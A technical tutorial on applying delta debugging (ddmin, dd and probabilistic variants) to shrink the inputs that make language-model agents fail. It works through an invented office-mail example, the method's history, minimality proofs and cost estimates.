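# Delta debugging for language-model agents: finding the smallest input that still causes a failure

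## What it means to reduce an input that makes an agent fail

Delta debugging is a family of software-testing methods that shrink an input on which a program fails. A tool removes part of the input, runs the program again, and leaves that part out if the failure still occurs. Repeating this produces a much shorter input that still causes the failure. Andreas Zeller introduced the idea in 1999, and a year later he and Ralf Hildebrandt introduced ddmin, the best-known algorithm. Programmers have long used delta debugging on files that crash compilers and web browsers. With some adjustments, it also works on agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling tools and reading the results before they act again.

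Take an invented office agent. A user asks it to send the quarterly report, attached to the request, to the company's bookkeepers. The agent has one tool for sending mail and another for looking up addresses in the company directory, which is up to date. Along with the request and the two tools, the model receives eight pieces of text:

1. an instruction to keep mail short and friendly
2. an instruction to send reports as PDF files
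3. a rule that reports go to the address in the distribution memo
4. the definition of a calendar tool
5. an earlier message in which the user thanks the agent for last month's figures
6. the distribution memo, two years old, with the address of a bookkeeping firm that the company has since left
7. the company's travel policy
8. a list of the files in the reports folder, which an earlier tool call returned

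Pieces 3 and 6 together cause the agent to mail the report to the old firm, and neither does so alone. Without the memo, the rule has nothing to refer to, so the agent looks up the bookkeepers in the directory and finds the right address. Without the rule, the agent has no reason to prefer a memo to the directory, so it again sends the report to the right address. The other six pieces don't affect the result.

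### Why reading the input is not enough

At every step, an agent's model receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages, any documents the user or system has supplied, and the results of earlier tool calls. These results accumulate as the agent works, and after an hour most of the text may be file listings and search results that no person has looked at.

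In the office example, a careful reader who knew the address was out of date would probably spot the old memo among eight short pieces. Finding the cause among two hundred messages would be harder, partly because of the length and partly because nothing in the wording of the rule or the memo marks either as relevant. The rule is sensible, and the memo was correct when someone wrote it. A reader can suspect them but still has to test the suspicion. Hildebrandt and Zeller make this point about ordinary programs in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. Program analysis can rule out some possible causes, because data with no path to the point of failure cannot have caused it. Only an experiment can prove that a circumstance is relevant, by changing it and making the failure disappear. With a language model, even ruling out causes is hard, since any passage in the input may influence any later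 word of the output.

### Elements, candidates, runs and the oracle

An element is one removable unit of the input. In the office case, the elements are the eight numbered pieces, while the request and the two tools stay in place. Splitting the same text into sentences might have given thirty elements instead. Hildebrandt and Zeller deliberately leave the definition open. They call an element a "change", which can be anything that influences how the program executes.

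A candidate is a reduced version of the input that has yet to be tested, such as the office input without elements 1 to 4. A run is one execution of the agent on a candidate. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a candidate still causes the target failure, which is the failure the reduction must preserve. For the office agent, the oracle can be a few lines of code that compare the outgoing mail's recipient with the old firm's address. An oracle call is one verdict on one candidate, and it may take several runs because a model can act differently on the same input. Test results for software-controlled machines can also vary between runs, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) develops a statistical form of reduction for these machines.

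Hildebrandt and Zeller use three verdicts, taken from a standard for testing frameworks. A test fails if it produces the failure in question, passes if the program behaves properly, and is unresolved if neither happens. The word "fail" can be confusing because it is the desired result here, since it means a smaller input still produces the failure. In the office case, the test fails if the agent emails the old firm, passes if it emails the current bookkeepers, and is unresolved if it stops before sending anything.

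A reduction starts with a full input that fails and a smallest possible input that passes. For a compiler, the smallest possible input is an empty file. For the office agent, it is the bare request with the two tools and none of the eight elements. The task is to find a small selection of elements that still causes the failure, which here is elements 3 and 6. Eight elements allow 256 selections, few enough to test them all, but forty allow more than a trillion. ddmin therefore tries to remove large blocks before small ones, and it stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

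### Where the method came from

In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) describes the failure that led to the method. A new release of the debugger GDB had stopped working properly with DDD, Zeller's graphical front end for it, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. Zeller's prototype grouped the changed lines into 8,721 separate changes, applied different subsets of these to the old release and tested each result. Rebuilding GDB took about six minutes, so trying the changes one by one would have taken 37 days. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Keeping related changes together, based on their directories, files and shared names, reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours.

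Both searches ended at the same line. The old release printed a message that began with "Arguments", the new release changed this to "Argument list", and DDD could not parse the new wording. Someone reading through 178,000 lines would have had little reason to suspect this one, because it looked like a harmless improvement in wording.

An earlier method at Cray Research applied changes in order until a test failed, which finds a single change that causes the failure. Zeller also wanted to catch what he called interference, where each change works on its own but the combination fails. The paper gives an example with eight changes, in which the program breaks only when changes 3 and 6 are applied together. The office case is also an example of interference.

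Delta debugging was extended from changes in a program to parts of an input through work on the Mozilla web browser. In the summer of 1999, Mozilla's engineers had more bug reports than they could handle, and many consisted of a whole web page and a remark that it did not work. A call for volunteers, reprinted in Linux Today's *The Gecko BugAThon 300*, listed 371 open bugs shared among four engineers, with 300 still to be reduced to a simple test case. Volunteers who simplified five reports earned an invitation to the launch party, and those who simplified twenty earned a signed T-shirt. One volunteer worked until 5:40 in the morning and simplified 18 reports on the first night.

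Mozilla's *The Gecko BugAThon* describes the procedure these people followed. They saved the page to their own machine, commented out parts that seemed unrelated to the bug, and checked every few minutes that the bug was still there. They were done once any further cut made it disappear. This is essentially delta debugging by hand, with a person choosing the cuts and acting as the oracle.

Hildebrandt and Zeller noted in 2000 that nobody had automated the reduction of failing inputs. The closest work they knew of was Don Slutz's testing of databases with machine-generated queries, in which he shortened a failing query by undoing the steps that had generated it. Their own algorithm, ddmin, didn't need to know how the input had been produced. They tried it on a report that Mozilla crashed while printing a page. From a recording of 95 user actions, ddmin took 82 test runs to isolate three: opening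 the print dialog from the keyboard, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The bug report had also described printing to a file and setting two margins to .50, but neither was needed to cause the crash. Another 57 runs cut the page itself from 896 lines to one. The two searches took 35 minutes in total, and Hildebrandt and Zeller then trimmed the remaining line by hand to the single tag `<SELECT>`.

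Zeller and Hildebrandt's 2002 journal paper, *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, explains the idea with an aeroplane that crashes shortly after take-off. It still crashes after the passenger seats are removed, and then the coffee machine, and so on until only the pilot, the wings, the runway, the fuel and the engines are left. Unlike an aeroplane, a program can crash a thousand times with little harm. An agent falls between the two, because one that sends real mail sends it again in every run unless the developer replaces the mail tool with a dummy.

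The 2002 paper adds a second procedure, which isolates a difference instead of shrinking an input. It cuts down the failing input while building up a passing one, until the two differ by as little as possible. On the last line of the Mozilla page, shrinking took 26 tests and isolating took 7. The isolated difference was one character, the opening bracket of the tag. The drawback is that a programmer has to keep the rest of the passing input in mind to understand the difference.

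In a 2025 retrospective that reuses the title *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt name the reduction of program inputs as the most popular application of delta debugging. Researchers have only recently applied the method to the text that goes into language models. *DDOR* (2026) uses it on prompts that models refuse without good reason, on the ground that it suits systems that testers can observe only through inputs and outputs. *SkillReducer* (2026) runs ddmin on the descriptions an agent uses to pick a skill, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task. It treats clauses as the elements to remove and tests whether the agent still picks the right skill. This reduction preserves correct behavior instead of a failure, which is possible because ddmin needs only a property that a test can check.

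### What a reduced input is good for

The most obvious use of a reduced input is diagnosis. John Regehr, who works on compiler testing, writes in *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging* that debugging is generally pretty easy once the failing input is small and most of it is relevant. A developer who sees only the rule and the memo will understand within a minute what went wrong in the office, but with the full history of a long session might first suspect the mail tool or the model.

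A reduced input also makes a good regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that an old failure has not come back. The request, the rule and the memo fit on half a page and cost little to run against each new model or version of the instructions. The full history costs more per run, and an unrelated edit can stop it from failing, which would look like a repair. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommend making simplification a routine part of automated testing, so that each failing test starts a reduction automatically.

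Reducing inputs also helps identify duplicate bug reports. Hildebrandt and Zeller point out that a bug report should be as specific as possible, so that an engineer can recreate the situation, while a test case should be as simple as possible, so that it covers the most general situation. Suppose one colleague complains that the agent sent the quarterly report to strangers, and another complains that it misdirected an audit file during a conversation about travel costs. The two histories have little text in common. If both reduce to the rule and the memo, the complaints describe the same problem, and engineers can group later reports of the same kind with them.

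More recently, some papers have given reduced inputs to another model to read. *SEDCoT* (2026) uses a language model to translate programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, and gives the model reduced failing cases so that irrelevant context does not distract it. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) gives reduced tests to models that repair code, and uses a language model to write the program that reduces the tests.

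### The order of work

Reducing an input starts with a narrow description of the target failure, such as "the report went to the old firm's address." The description "the report did not reach the bookkeepers" is too broad because it also covers an agent that sends no mail at all, and the reduction could end with an input that causes that failure instead. The tutorial *Delta Debugging* gives the equivalent for compilers, where an oracle that accepts any error message may let the reducer shrink a program into a plain syntax error.

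Next the developer chooses the elements and decides what must stay in place. Larger elements require fewer tests but give a coarser answer. The developer can start with whole documents and switch to sentences once only a few documents are left, much as Hildebrandt and Zeller cut the Mozilla page first by lines and then within the remaining line.

The next step is to define the oracle, including how many runs each verdict is based on. The oracle has to work without a person, since a reduction can call it hundreds of times. After that, ddmin can start, which takes computing time but almost no thought.

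The reduced input still needs confirming, because a model that varies from run to run can pass or fail a test by chance during the reduction. The developer runs the reduced input several more times, and also runs each version of it with one more element removed. In the office case, that means running the rule and the memo together, the rule alone, and the memo alone.

The two elements together are enough to cause the failure, but the reduction doesn't show which one to change. Deleting the memo would stop this particular mail, but under the same rule the agent would still use the next outdated memo. A developer might therefore prefer to rewrite the rule so that the agent takes addresses from the directory.

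## How ddmin works and what it guarantees

ddmin builds on advice that Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike gave programmers in a textbook: throw away half of the input, check whether the output is still wrong, and if it isn't, restore that half and throw away the other. This works as long as one half is enough to cause the failure. It gets stuck on the office agent, because the rule (element 3) is in the first half of the eight elements and the memo (element 6) is in the second. ddmin adds a way to carry on from there.

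### The steps

Zeller and Hildebrandt describe two ways to continue when neither half fails. One is to remove a smaller part of the input, which makes the failure more likely to survive but shortens the input only a little each time. The other is to keep only a smaller part, which shortens the input a lot but usually makes the failure disappear. ddmin tries both by dividing the current input into more blocks, then testing each block alone and each block's complement, which is the rest of the current input.

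The number of blocks is called the granularity, written n, and it starts at 2. ddmin then repeats these steps:

1. Divide the current input into n blocks of roughly equal size.
2. Test each block alone. If one fails, make it the current input, set n back to 2 and return to step 1.
3. Test each complement. If one fails, make it the current input, lower n by one (but never below 2) and return to step 1.
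4. If no test failed and n is smaller than the number of elements, double n, or set it to the number of elements if doubling would exceed that. Return to step 1.
5. Otherwise stop and return the current input.

Lowering n by one in step 3 keeps the blocks the same size. Suppose ddmin has divided an input into 32 blocks and the failure still occurs without the thirtieth. ddmin then goes on trying to remove the other 31 one at a time. If it went back to two blocks, it would have to work through halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths again before it reached blocks of this size.

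Testing a candidate can return "pass", "fail" or "unresolved", and ddmin accepts the candidate only if the verdict is "fail". Otherwise, it restores the elements it removed. It does this both when the office agent sends the report to the right address, which is a pass, and when the agent stops before sending anything, which is unresolved.

The procedure assumes that the full input fails and that the input with every element removed does not, so both are worth checking first. The Debugging Book, an online textbook, gives the example of a function that raises an error whenever one string occurs inside another. Starting from "foo" and "foobar", the reducer returns two empty strings, because an empty string counts as part of any string. If the office agent misdirected the report when given only the request, its eight elements would reduce to nothing, and the developer would have to look for the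 cause in the request, the tools or the model.

### The office case, step by step

The table shows ddmin running on the eight office elements, where a candidate fails if it contains both 3 and 6 and passes otherwise. Each row is one round. The third column lists only the candidates ddmin has not tested before, in the order it tests them. The fourth counts every verdict ddmin uses in that round, including repeats.

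| Current input | Blocks | New candidates | Verdicts requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | 4 | None fails, so n becomes 4 |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 5 | The last fails, so n becomes 3 |
| {3,4,5,6,7,8} | 3 | {3,4,7,8}, {3,4,5,6} | 6 | The last fails, so n becomes 2 |
| {3,4,5,6} | 2 | none | 4 | None fails, so n becomes 4 |
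| {3,4,5,6} | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {4,5,6}, {3,5,6} | 6 | The last fails, so n becomes 3 |
| {3,5,6} | 3 | {3,6} | 5 | It fails, so n becomes 2 |
| {3,6} | 2 | none | 4 | None fails, so ddmin stops |

ddmin first tests each half of the input. The rule and the memo are in different halves, so the agent finds the right address both times. With four blocks, no single block contains both the rule and the memo, but the first complement (everything except the first block) does, so ddmin drops the two instructions about style and file format. It then drops the travel policy and the file list, then the calendar tool, and finally the user's thanks.

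After the check that the full input fails, this takes 16 distinct tests. The rounds include 34 tests in total, but 18 of them are repeats. With two blocks, for instance, each complement is the other block. Zeller and Hildebrandt leave the caching of earlier verdicts to the test function. *DD.py*, the original Python implementation (Zeller, 2001), caches them by default. Without a cache, the office agent would have to run more than twice as often.

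The 2002 paper traces another eight-element case, in which the failure needs elements 1, 7 and 8. It reports 19 different tests, but two of these repeat earlier candidates, so 17 are distinct.

### The Mozilla printing crash

ddmin works in the same way when the elements are user actions or lines of a web page. For the Mozilla crash, Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded 711 events from the window system. They kept the 95 that came from the user and filtered out the rest, such as notices that a window needed redrawing. Their oracle started the browser, replayed the selected actions and waited a few seconds. If Mozilla crashed in that time, the test failed. Otherwise the oracle closed the browser and recorded a pass.

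| What ddmin reduced | Before | After | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| User actions | 95 | 3 | 82 |
| Lines of the page | 896 | 1 | 57 |
| Characters of the last line | 40 | 8 | 26 |

The first reduction took 21 minutes. One of the actions it removed was releasing the P key after the keyboard shortcut for printing, which few people would think to leave out of a bug report. Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced the 39,094-character page first by lines and then by characters. In the 2002 paper, ddmin also did the last step, which they had earlier done by hand, and found the same tag, `<SELECT>`.

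The line reduction was quick because one line was enough to crash the browser, which often let ddmin keep a single block and discard the rest. In the office case, no block ever fails alone, so ddmin makes progress only when a complement fails.

### What 1-minimal means

Write c for a set of elements and test(c) for the oracle's verdict on it. The set c is 1-minimal if

- test(c) = fail, and
- test(c − {e}) ≠ fail for every element e in c.

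In words, the input still fails, but removing any single element makes it stop failing. ddmin's result always has this property if the oracle is fixed, meaning it always gives the same verdict on the same candidate. The proof has three parts.

First, ddmin stops. Every round either removes at least one element or raises the number of blocks, which cannot exceed the number of elements.

Second, the result fails. The full input failed, and ddmin only ever replaces the current input with a candidate that has just failed.

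Third, the result no longer fails if any single element is removed. ddmin stops only when each block is a single element and no complement has failed. The complements are then all the inputs that can be made by removing one element from the result. If only one element is left, removing it gives the empty selection, which by assumption does not fail.

A fixed oracle matters in the second and third parts because both rely on verdicts from earlier tests. The Debugging Book warns that delta debugging will give random results if the function being tested sometimes fails and sometimes passes. Agents cause this problem unless the oracle combines enough runs to make its verdicts stable.

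Removing any single element from ddmin's result gives a test that does not fail, but unresolved tests also count as not failing. An element can stay in the result merely because the program cannot run without it. Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced a C program that crashed the GCC compiler from 755 characters to 77. Many of those 77 are brackets and semicolons that play no part in the bug, but without them the compiler rejects the program before it reaches the faulty code. In an agent's input, a closing tag or a required field can stay in the result for the same reason.

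### Smaller failing inputs that ddmin can miss

Zeller and Hildebrandt define two properties stronger than 1-minimality, but ddmin guarantees neither. A failing input is *minimal* if no smaller selection of its own elements fails. It is a *global minimum* if no smaller selection from the original input fails. Every global minimum is minimal, and every minimal input is 1-minimal, but neither statement holds in reverse. Checking that an input of k elements is minimal can take 2^k − 2 tests, and finding a global minimum can require testing nearly every selection from the original input.

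Suppose an office agent receives four elements: the rule (1), the memo (2), the travel policy (3) and a message that states the old firm's address outright (4). The agent misdirects the report if it has both 1 and 2, or if it has 4. ddmin tests the first half, {1,2}, and the failure occurs. It then finds that neither element causes the failure alone, so it returns {1,2}. This result is minimal, but {4} is smaller. With the elements in reverse order, the first half would have been {4,3}, and ddmin would have returned {4}. The result depends on the order in which ddmin tests the blocks.

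For example, the Mozilla page contained several SELECT tags, and ddmin returned one of them. Zeller and Hildebrandt chose to follow the first block that fails because they thought it wiser to fix one failure before looking for similar ones.

ddmin can also return an input that is 1-minimal without being minimal. Take four elements a, b, c and d, and suppose that only {a,b,c,d} and {a,c} fail. This happens if a is the rule, c is the memo, and b and d are an opening and a closing tag around the memo, in a system that refuses any prompt with an unmatched tag. ddmin tests the two halves, then the four single elements, then the four sets of three. None fails, so it returns all four elements. To reach {a,c} it would have to remove both tags in one step, and b and d are never in the same block.

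With a result this small, a developer can test the remaining subsets directly. Four elements have 14 non-empty proper subsets, and ddmin has already tested ten, so four more tests would find {a,c}. Zeller and Hildebrandt also call a result n-minimal if no removal of up to n elements preserves the failure. Here n is a chosen limit, not the number of blocks. A check for 2-minimality would also find the pair of tags.

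Because of pairs like this, ddmin can leave a large input much bigger than necessary. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, reduced a 95.4 KiB C program that crashed an old version of GCC. A variant of ddmin that worked on single bytes made 232,803 oracle calls and stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace, because no single byte could be removed. Their own tool, which uses the oracle's results to infer where words end and which brackets match, reached 151 bytes in 3,023 calls. A claim that an input is 1-minimal therefore means little unless the reader knows what the elements were.

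### Monotonicity

A failure is monotone if adding elements to a failing input never makes the failure disappear, so no part of a non-failing input can fail. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity as one of three core assumptions of delta debugging. The other two are unambiguity (the failure has only one cause among the elements) and consistency (every candidate gives a definite verdict). The proof that ddmin's result is 1-minimal uses none of these assumptions, but they affect what else a developer can conclude from the result.

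If the failure is monotone, every 1-minimal input is also minimal. Suppose c is 1-minimal but some smaller part s of it fails. Some element e of c is missing from s, so c − {e} contains all of s. By monotonicity, c − {e} also fails, which contradicts c being 1-minimal. The argument does not apply to the case with the two tags because {a,c} fails and {a,b,c} does not, so that failure is not monotone.

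Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that ddmin finds the smallest failing input. The example with the two sources of the old address is monotone, yet ddmin returns two elements although one is enough to cause the failure. If the failure is monotone and has only one minimal cause, every failing input contains that cause, and ddmin returns exactly that cause.

Monotonicity also allows ddmin to skip tests. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) points out that once a set has passed, its subsets must pass too, so they don't need testing. In the office case, this reduces the number of tests from 16 to 8. For example, after {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} have passed, none of the four pairs needs testing.

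The shortcut is risky for prompts, because one passage can cancel another. Consider four elements:

1. an instruction to mail reports to the old firm
2. a note that the firm has been replaced
3. the travel policy
4. a later message telling the agent to ignore the note

The full input fails, and so does the instruction alone ({1}), but the instruction and the note together ({1,2}) pass. Ordinary ddmin tests {1,2} and {3,4}, then {1}, which fails, and returns the instruction. With the shortcut, ddmin skips {1} because {1,2} has passed. It then tests {1,3,4} and {1,4}, and returns {1,4}. This result is not even 1-minimal, because the input still fails without the message about the note. The shortcut is off by default in Zeller's Python code, and should probably stay off for agents.

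A violation can occur without an explicit contradiction. For example, a long document on another subject may distract the model from the instruction that causes the failure, and removing part of that document may bring the failure back. Developers can expect some violations whenever they reduce a prompt, so smaller versions of a prompt that passes may still fail.

ddmin can return an input that fails for a different reason than the original did. Zeller and Hildebrandt describe this problem in ordinary programs, using the example of a program that fails whenever a web page opens a tag without closing it. The input `<A></A><B>` fails because `<B>` is unclosed. ddmin may split the input after `<A>`, find that `<A>` alone fails, and return it. This result is 1-minimal, but `<A>` did not cause the original failure, because `</A>` closed it. The oracle cannot easily detect this, since finding every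 element that undoes a failure would mean testing all the larger inputs that contain the result.

When Hildebrandt and Zeller presented ddmin in 2000, they wrote that it suits failures of the form "1 and 2 and 3 together". They listed failures of the form "1 or 2" and "not 1" as an open issue.

Searching for the element that prevents the failure is a partial remedy for the "not" case. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller did this with the GCC crash, which disappeared when all 31 documented optimization options were switched on. He treated the options as elements and swapped the verdicts, so that a test "failed" when the compiler worked. Seven tests found one option that prevented the crash. With that option set aside, another seven found a second, and the remaining 29 together did not prevent the crash. Swapping the verdicts also works for an agent that misbehaves on a short prompt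 and behaves well on a longer one. The elements are then the passages found only in the longer prompt, and the reduction returns a small set of them that is enough to stop the failure.

### Testing only complements

Some implementations, including the ddmin code in The Debugging Book, leave out step 2 and never test a block alone. The results are still 1-minimal, because the proof uses only the complements from the last round. In the office case, this version follows the same path and ends on the same two elements. It needs 12 distinct tests instead of 16, and 14 verdicts instead of 34.

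The saving in tests is small once earlier verdicts are cached. In *Practical Improvements to the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm*, Hodován and Kiss (2016) compared variants of ddmin in more than 1,000 reductions. They note that the original order, which tests blocks first, reuses many earlier verdicts, and that counting these as tests would make their changes appear to cut the number of tests by as much as 90% in some cases.

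If a failure is monotone, testing blocks after the first round is mostly unnecessary. When ddmin cuts every block in two, each new block is part of an old one that did not cause the failure, so it cannot cause the failure either. Testing blocks is useful when the failure is not monotone. Suppose an input consists of a harmful instruction (1), an opening tag (2), a document (3) and a closing tag (4). The instruction causes the failure by itself, and the system again refuses unmatched tags. Full ddmin tests both halves, which the system refuses, then tests the instruction alone and returns it. The version without step 2 removes the document but then cannot remove either tag, because that would leave the other unmatched. It returns the instruction with an empty pair of tags.

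The order of the steps also varies. The tutorial *Delta Debugging* describes a ddmin that tests complements before blocks, the reverse of the 2002 paper. Kumbhakern and Gopinath use a version that only deletes. It goes through the input deleting smaller and smaller blocks, continues after a successful deletion without restarting, and finishes by trying to delete each element individually until no single element can be removed. That last scan makes the result 1-minimal. These versions can return different inputs from the same failure, so anyone who publishes a reduction should name the version used as well as the remaining elements.

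### Narrowing a difference with dd

dd is the 2002 paper's procedure for isolating a difference. It starts with one input that passes and a larger one that fails and contains everything in the first.

In each round, dd divides the elements that appear only in the failing input into n blocks. For each block, it can test the passing input with the block added and the failing input with the block removed. A tested input that fails can become the new failing input, and one that passes can become the new passing input, which narrows the difference between the two.

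If adding a block makes the passing input fail, or removing it makes the failing input pass, the difference shrinks to that block and n returns to 2. If the passing input still passes with the block added, or the failing input still fails with it removed, the block drops out of the difference and n falls by one, but never below 2. dd doubles n only when every test in a round is unresolved. If the blocks are already single elements at that point, it stops.

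In the office case, every test either passes or fails, and dd can finish in three tests. It starts with the empty selection, which passes, and all eight elements, which fail. The candidate {1,2,3,4} passes and becomes the new passing input. Adding 5 and 6 produces a failure, so {1,2,3,4,5,6} becomes the new failing input. Then {1,2,3,4,5} passes, so the passing and failing inputs differ only in element 6, the memo.

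This is much faster than ddmin's 16 tests, but the result is harder to use. Both inputs now contain the rule, along with four elements unrelated to the failure. A developer who sees only the memo would learn that removing it helps, but not why the agent trusted it. The Debugging Book has a smaller example, the expression `1 + 2 * 3 / 0`. ddmin reduces it to `3/0`, which is clear on its own, while dd returns the difference `/0`, which makes sense only next to the 3 that both inputs share.

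dd relies on the distinction between passing and unresolved tests, which ddmin ignores. Every pass lets dd enlarge the passing input, while an unresolved test changes neither the passing nor the failing input. If an oracle reported a pass only for the starting passing input and called every other non-failing candidate unresolved, dd would behave exactly like ddmin. If no test is ever unresolved, dd always ends with a difference of one element. For the GCC crash, where Zeller and Hildebrandt counted programs that did not compile as unresolved, dd ended with a difference of two characters after 59 tests, compared with more than 700 tests for ddmin.

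dd's advantage over ddmin shrinks when many tests are unresolved. Zeller and Hildebrandt also fed random characters to nroff, a program that formats documents, and counted a crash as the same failure only if it occurred at the same place in the code. On one input of 100,000 characters, 390 of dd's 473 tests were unresolved, and it ended with a difference of 17 characters instead of one. ddmin took 5,565 tests on the same input and left 61 characters. An agent that often stops before finishing its task would also produce many unresolved tests, so dd would probably need more tests on it than the office case suggests.

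## How many runs a reduction needs

Oracle calls take up nearly all the time in a reduction. ddmin chooses its next candidate almost instantly, but each oracle call runs the agent at least once, and usually several times because the agent's behavior varies. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the manuscript of the 2002 paper, Zeller derives the best-case and worst-case number of calls ddmin makes. For 40 elements, these are about 11 and 1,720.

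### The best and worst cases

ddmin is fastest when one element causes the failure by itself, whatever else is present. One of the two halves then always fails, so ddmin never needs more than two blocks. Each round takes at most two calls and halves the input. With n elements (n now counts elements, not blocks), there are about log₂ n rounds, which gives a bound of 2·log₂ n calls. For 40 elements that is 10.6. The exact number depends on where the element is. ddmin needs five calls if it comes first and twelve if it comes last, because 40 does not halve evenly all the way down.

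In the worst case, ddmin makes n² + 3n calls on an input of n elements, or 1,720 calls for 40 elements. At first no candidate fails, so ddmin keeps doubling the number of blocks until each block is a single element. A round with b blocks takes 2b calls, one for each block and one for each complement, and these rounds add up to about 4n calls. After that, ddmin removes one element per round, and each time only the last complement it tries fails. These rounds take 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n calls.

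A long conversation can come close to the worst case. Suppose an agent receives 40 messages. Each message from 2 to 39 replies to the one before it, and the system rejects any history that contains a reply without its predecessor. Message 40 is a separate request that triggers the failure, but only if message 1 is also present. ddmin can therefore remove only an unbroken run of messages that ends at 39. As long as blocks hold more than one message, the block with message 39 also contains message 40, so ddmin can't remove anything. Once the blocks are single messages, it removes 39, then 38, and so on, one per round. It needs 1,724 verdicts to reduce the conversation to messages 1 and 40, slightly more than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the number of elements is a power of two.

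The developer can avoid almost all of this by keeping message 40 in place and never letting ddmin remove it. Each time ddmin halves the remaining messages, the first half then reproduces the failure, so ddmin finishes in five calls.

Most reductions need far fewer tests than the worst case. Reducing the office agent's eight elements took 16 distinct tests, between a lower bound of 6 and an upper bound of 88. Reducing the 95 user actions in the Mozilla crash took 82 tests, compared with 9,310 from the worst-case formula.

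The number of elements left at the end often affects the number of tests more than the number at the start, because ddmin must try removing every remaining element before it can stop. For example, ddmin reduced random inputs that Zeller had used to crash Unix programs. For CRTPLOT, a graphics program, it cut a million characters to one in 24 tests. For FLEX, which generates text scanners, it cut another million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 additional tests to remove one more character. Reaching a small result can also take many tests. One input to the typesetting program TROFF took 22,493 tests to reduce to seven characters.

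### From oracle calls to tokens and hours

If each verdict takes five runs, the bounds for 40 elements become about 55 and 8,600 runs. The table gives more detailed estimates for two invented cases, also with five runs per verdict. Each element is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and each run lasts 30 seconds. The oracle stores earlier verdicts, so only new candidates need runs.

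| | One cause, last of 40 elements | Chain of 40 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle calls | 12 | 893 |
| Runs | 60 | 4,465 |
| Input tokens | 200,000 | 55 million |
| Time, one run after another | 30 minutes | 37 hours |
| Time, all runs in a round at once | 3 minutes | 22 minutes |

The search uses fewer tokens than the same number of runs on the full input would, because candidates shrink as the search succeeds. In the chain, 4,465 runs on the full input would use 89 million tokens. In the case with one cause, the twelve candidates contain 80 elements in total, so testing each candidate once uses as many tokens as reading the full input twice.

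A real agent will usually use more tokens than this. The request, the tool definitions and anything else that stays in place add the same number of tokens to every run. An agent that takes ten steps also reads its history ten times, and the history grows as it works. A shorter input doesn't always shorten the run, because an agent missing a necessary instruction may take extra steps looking for it. A limit on the number of steps prevents one bad candidate from using up the budget.

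Waiting time is easier to reduce than tokens. The five runs behind a verdict are independent, and so are the candidates within a round, so they can all run at the same time. The rounds must run in order, because each starts from the input the last one left. In *Practical Improvements to the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm*, Hodován and Kiss ran the tests of each round in parallel, in one version testing blocks and complements together. On a server with 24 processor cores, their improvements cut the total time to between a quarter and a fifth of the original, and the results were still 1-minimal.

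Running tests in parallel can waste some of them. If the first of 32 complements fails, a sequential search moves on after one call, while a parallel search has already started all 32. *Enhancements of Automated Test Case Reduction* (Vince, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to abort the other tests as soon as one candidate fails. An aborted compiler test wastes only a little processor time, but the developer has probably already paid for the input tokens of an aborted model call. It therefore makes sense to run fewer candidates at once when saving money matters more than saving time.

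Running tests in parallel can also change the result. If several candidates in a round fail, the one that finishes first becomes the new current input, and which one finishes first can vary between reductions. On Hodován and Kiss's browser test pages, the difference was at most three lines. A developer who needs a repeatable result can instead choose the failing candidate that comes first in ddmin's order, but then has to wait for any earlier candidates to finish.

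### Ways to save calls

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to cache earlier verdicts. In the chain of messages, a cache reduces the 1,724 verdicts that ddmin needs to 893 oracle calls. With a random model, however, a cached verdict that was wrong by chance stays wrong for the rest of the reduction. It is therefore better to store the number of runs and failures than only the verdict, so that the developer can later add runs to a doubtful candidate without starting again.

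Changing the order of the tests, or skipping some of them, also saves runs. Hodován and Kiss reduced six web pages of 959 to 3,769 lines that crashed two browser engines. With caching on, testing complements before blocks saved 12–17% of the tests, and not testing single blocks at all saved 35–40%. When the tests ran one after another, both variants returned the same pages as the original algorithm. Keeping a single block had worked only in the first round, when there are just two blocks and each is the other's complement. The middle of a web page or a program rarely works without its beginning and end, and the same is probably true of a slice from the middle of an agent's history.

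Reducing large elements before small ones takes far fewer calls in the worst case than starting with the small ones. Suppose each of 40 messages contains ten sentences. The formula gives 161,200 calls if the elements are the 400 sentences, but 1,720 if they are the messages. If two messages are left, reducing their 20 sentences takes at most about 460 more. The result is still 1-minimal in sentences, because the second reduction tries removing each remaining sentence.

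Finally, a developer can set a budget and stop when it runs out. ddmin always keeps an input that has failed, so stopping early still gives a usable result. In the FLEX case, a budget of 500 tests would have produced an input within one character of the final one. However, the result may not be 1-minimal, so anyone publishing it should call it the smallest failing input found.

It also makes sense to reserve some calls to confirm the result. If six elements are left, confirmation takes six calls, one for each version with a single element removed, plus a few more runs of the reduced input.

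### Estimating which elements the failure needs

Researchers have also changed the algorithm itself. They measured the gains on compilers, an XML database and ordinary programs, where a test normally gives the same result every time. None of these benchmarks includes a language model, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what a developer would save on an agent.

Probabilistic delta debugging, or ProbDD, gives each element a probability of being in the final result. All elements start with the same value, such as 0.2. ProbDD then repeats these steps:

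1. Sort the elements from the lowest probability to the highest.
2. Take elements from the front of the list for removal, choosing the number that gives the largest expected reduction. For a set S, this is the size of S multiplied by the probability that the failure needs none of its elements.
3. Test the input without S. If it fails, remove S for good. Otherwise, restore S and raise the probability of each element in it.
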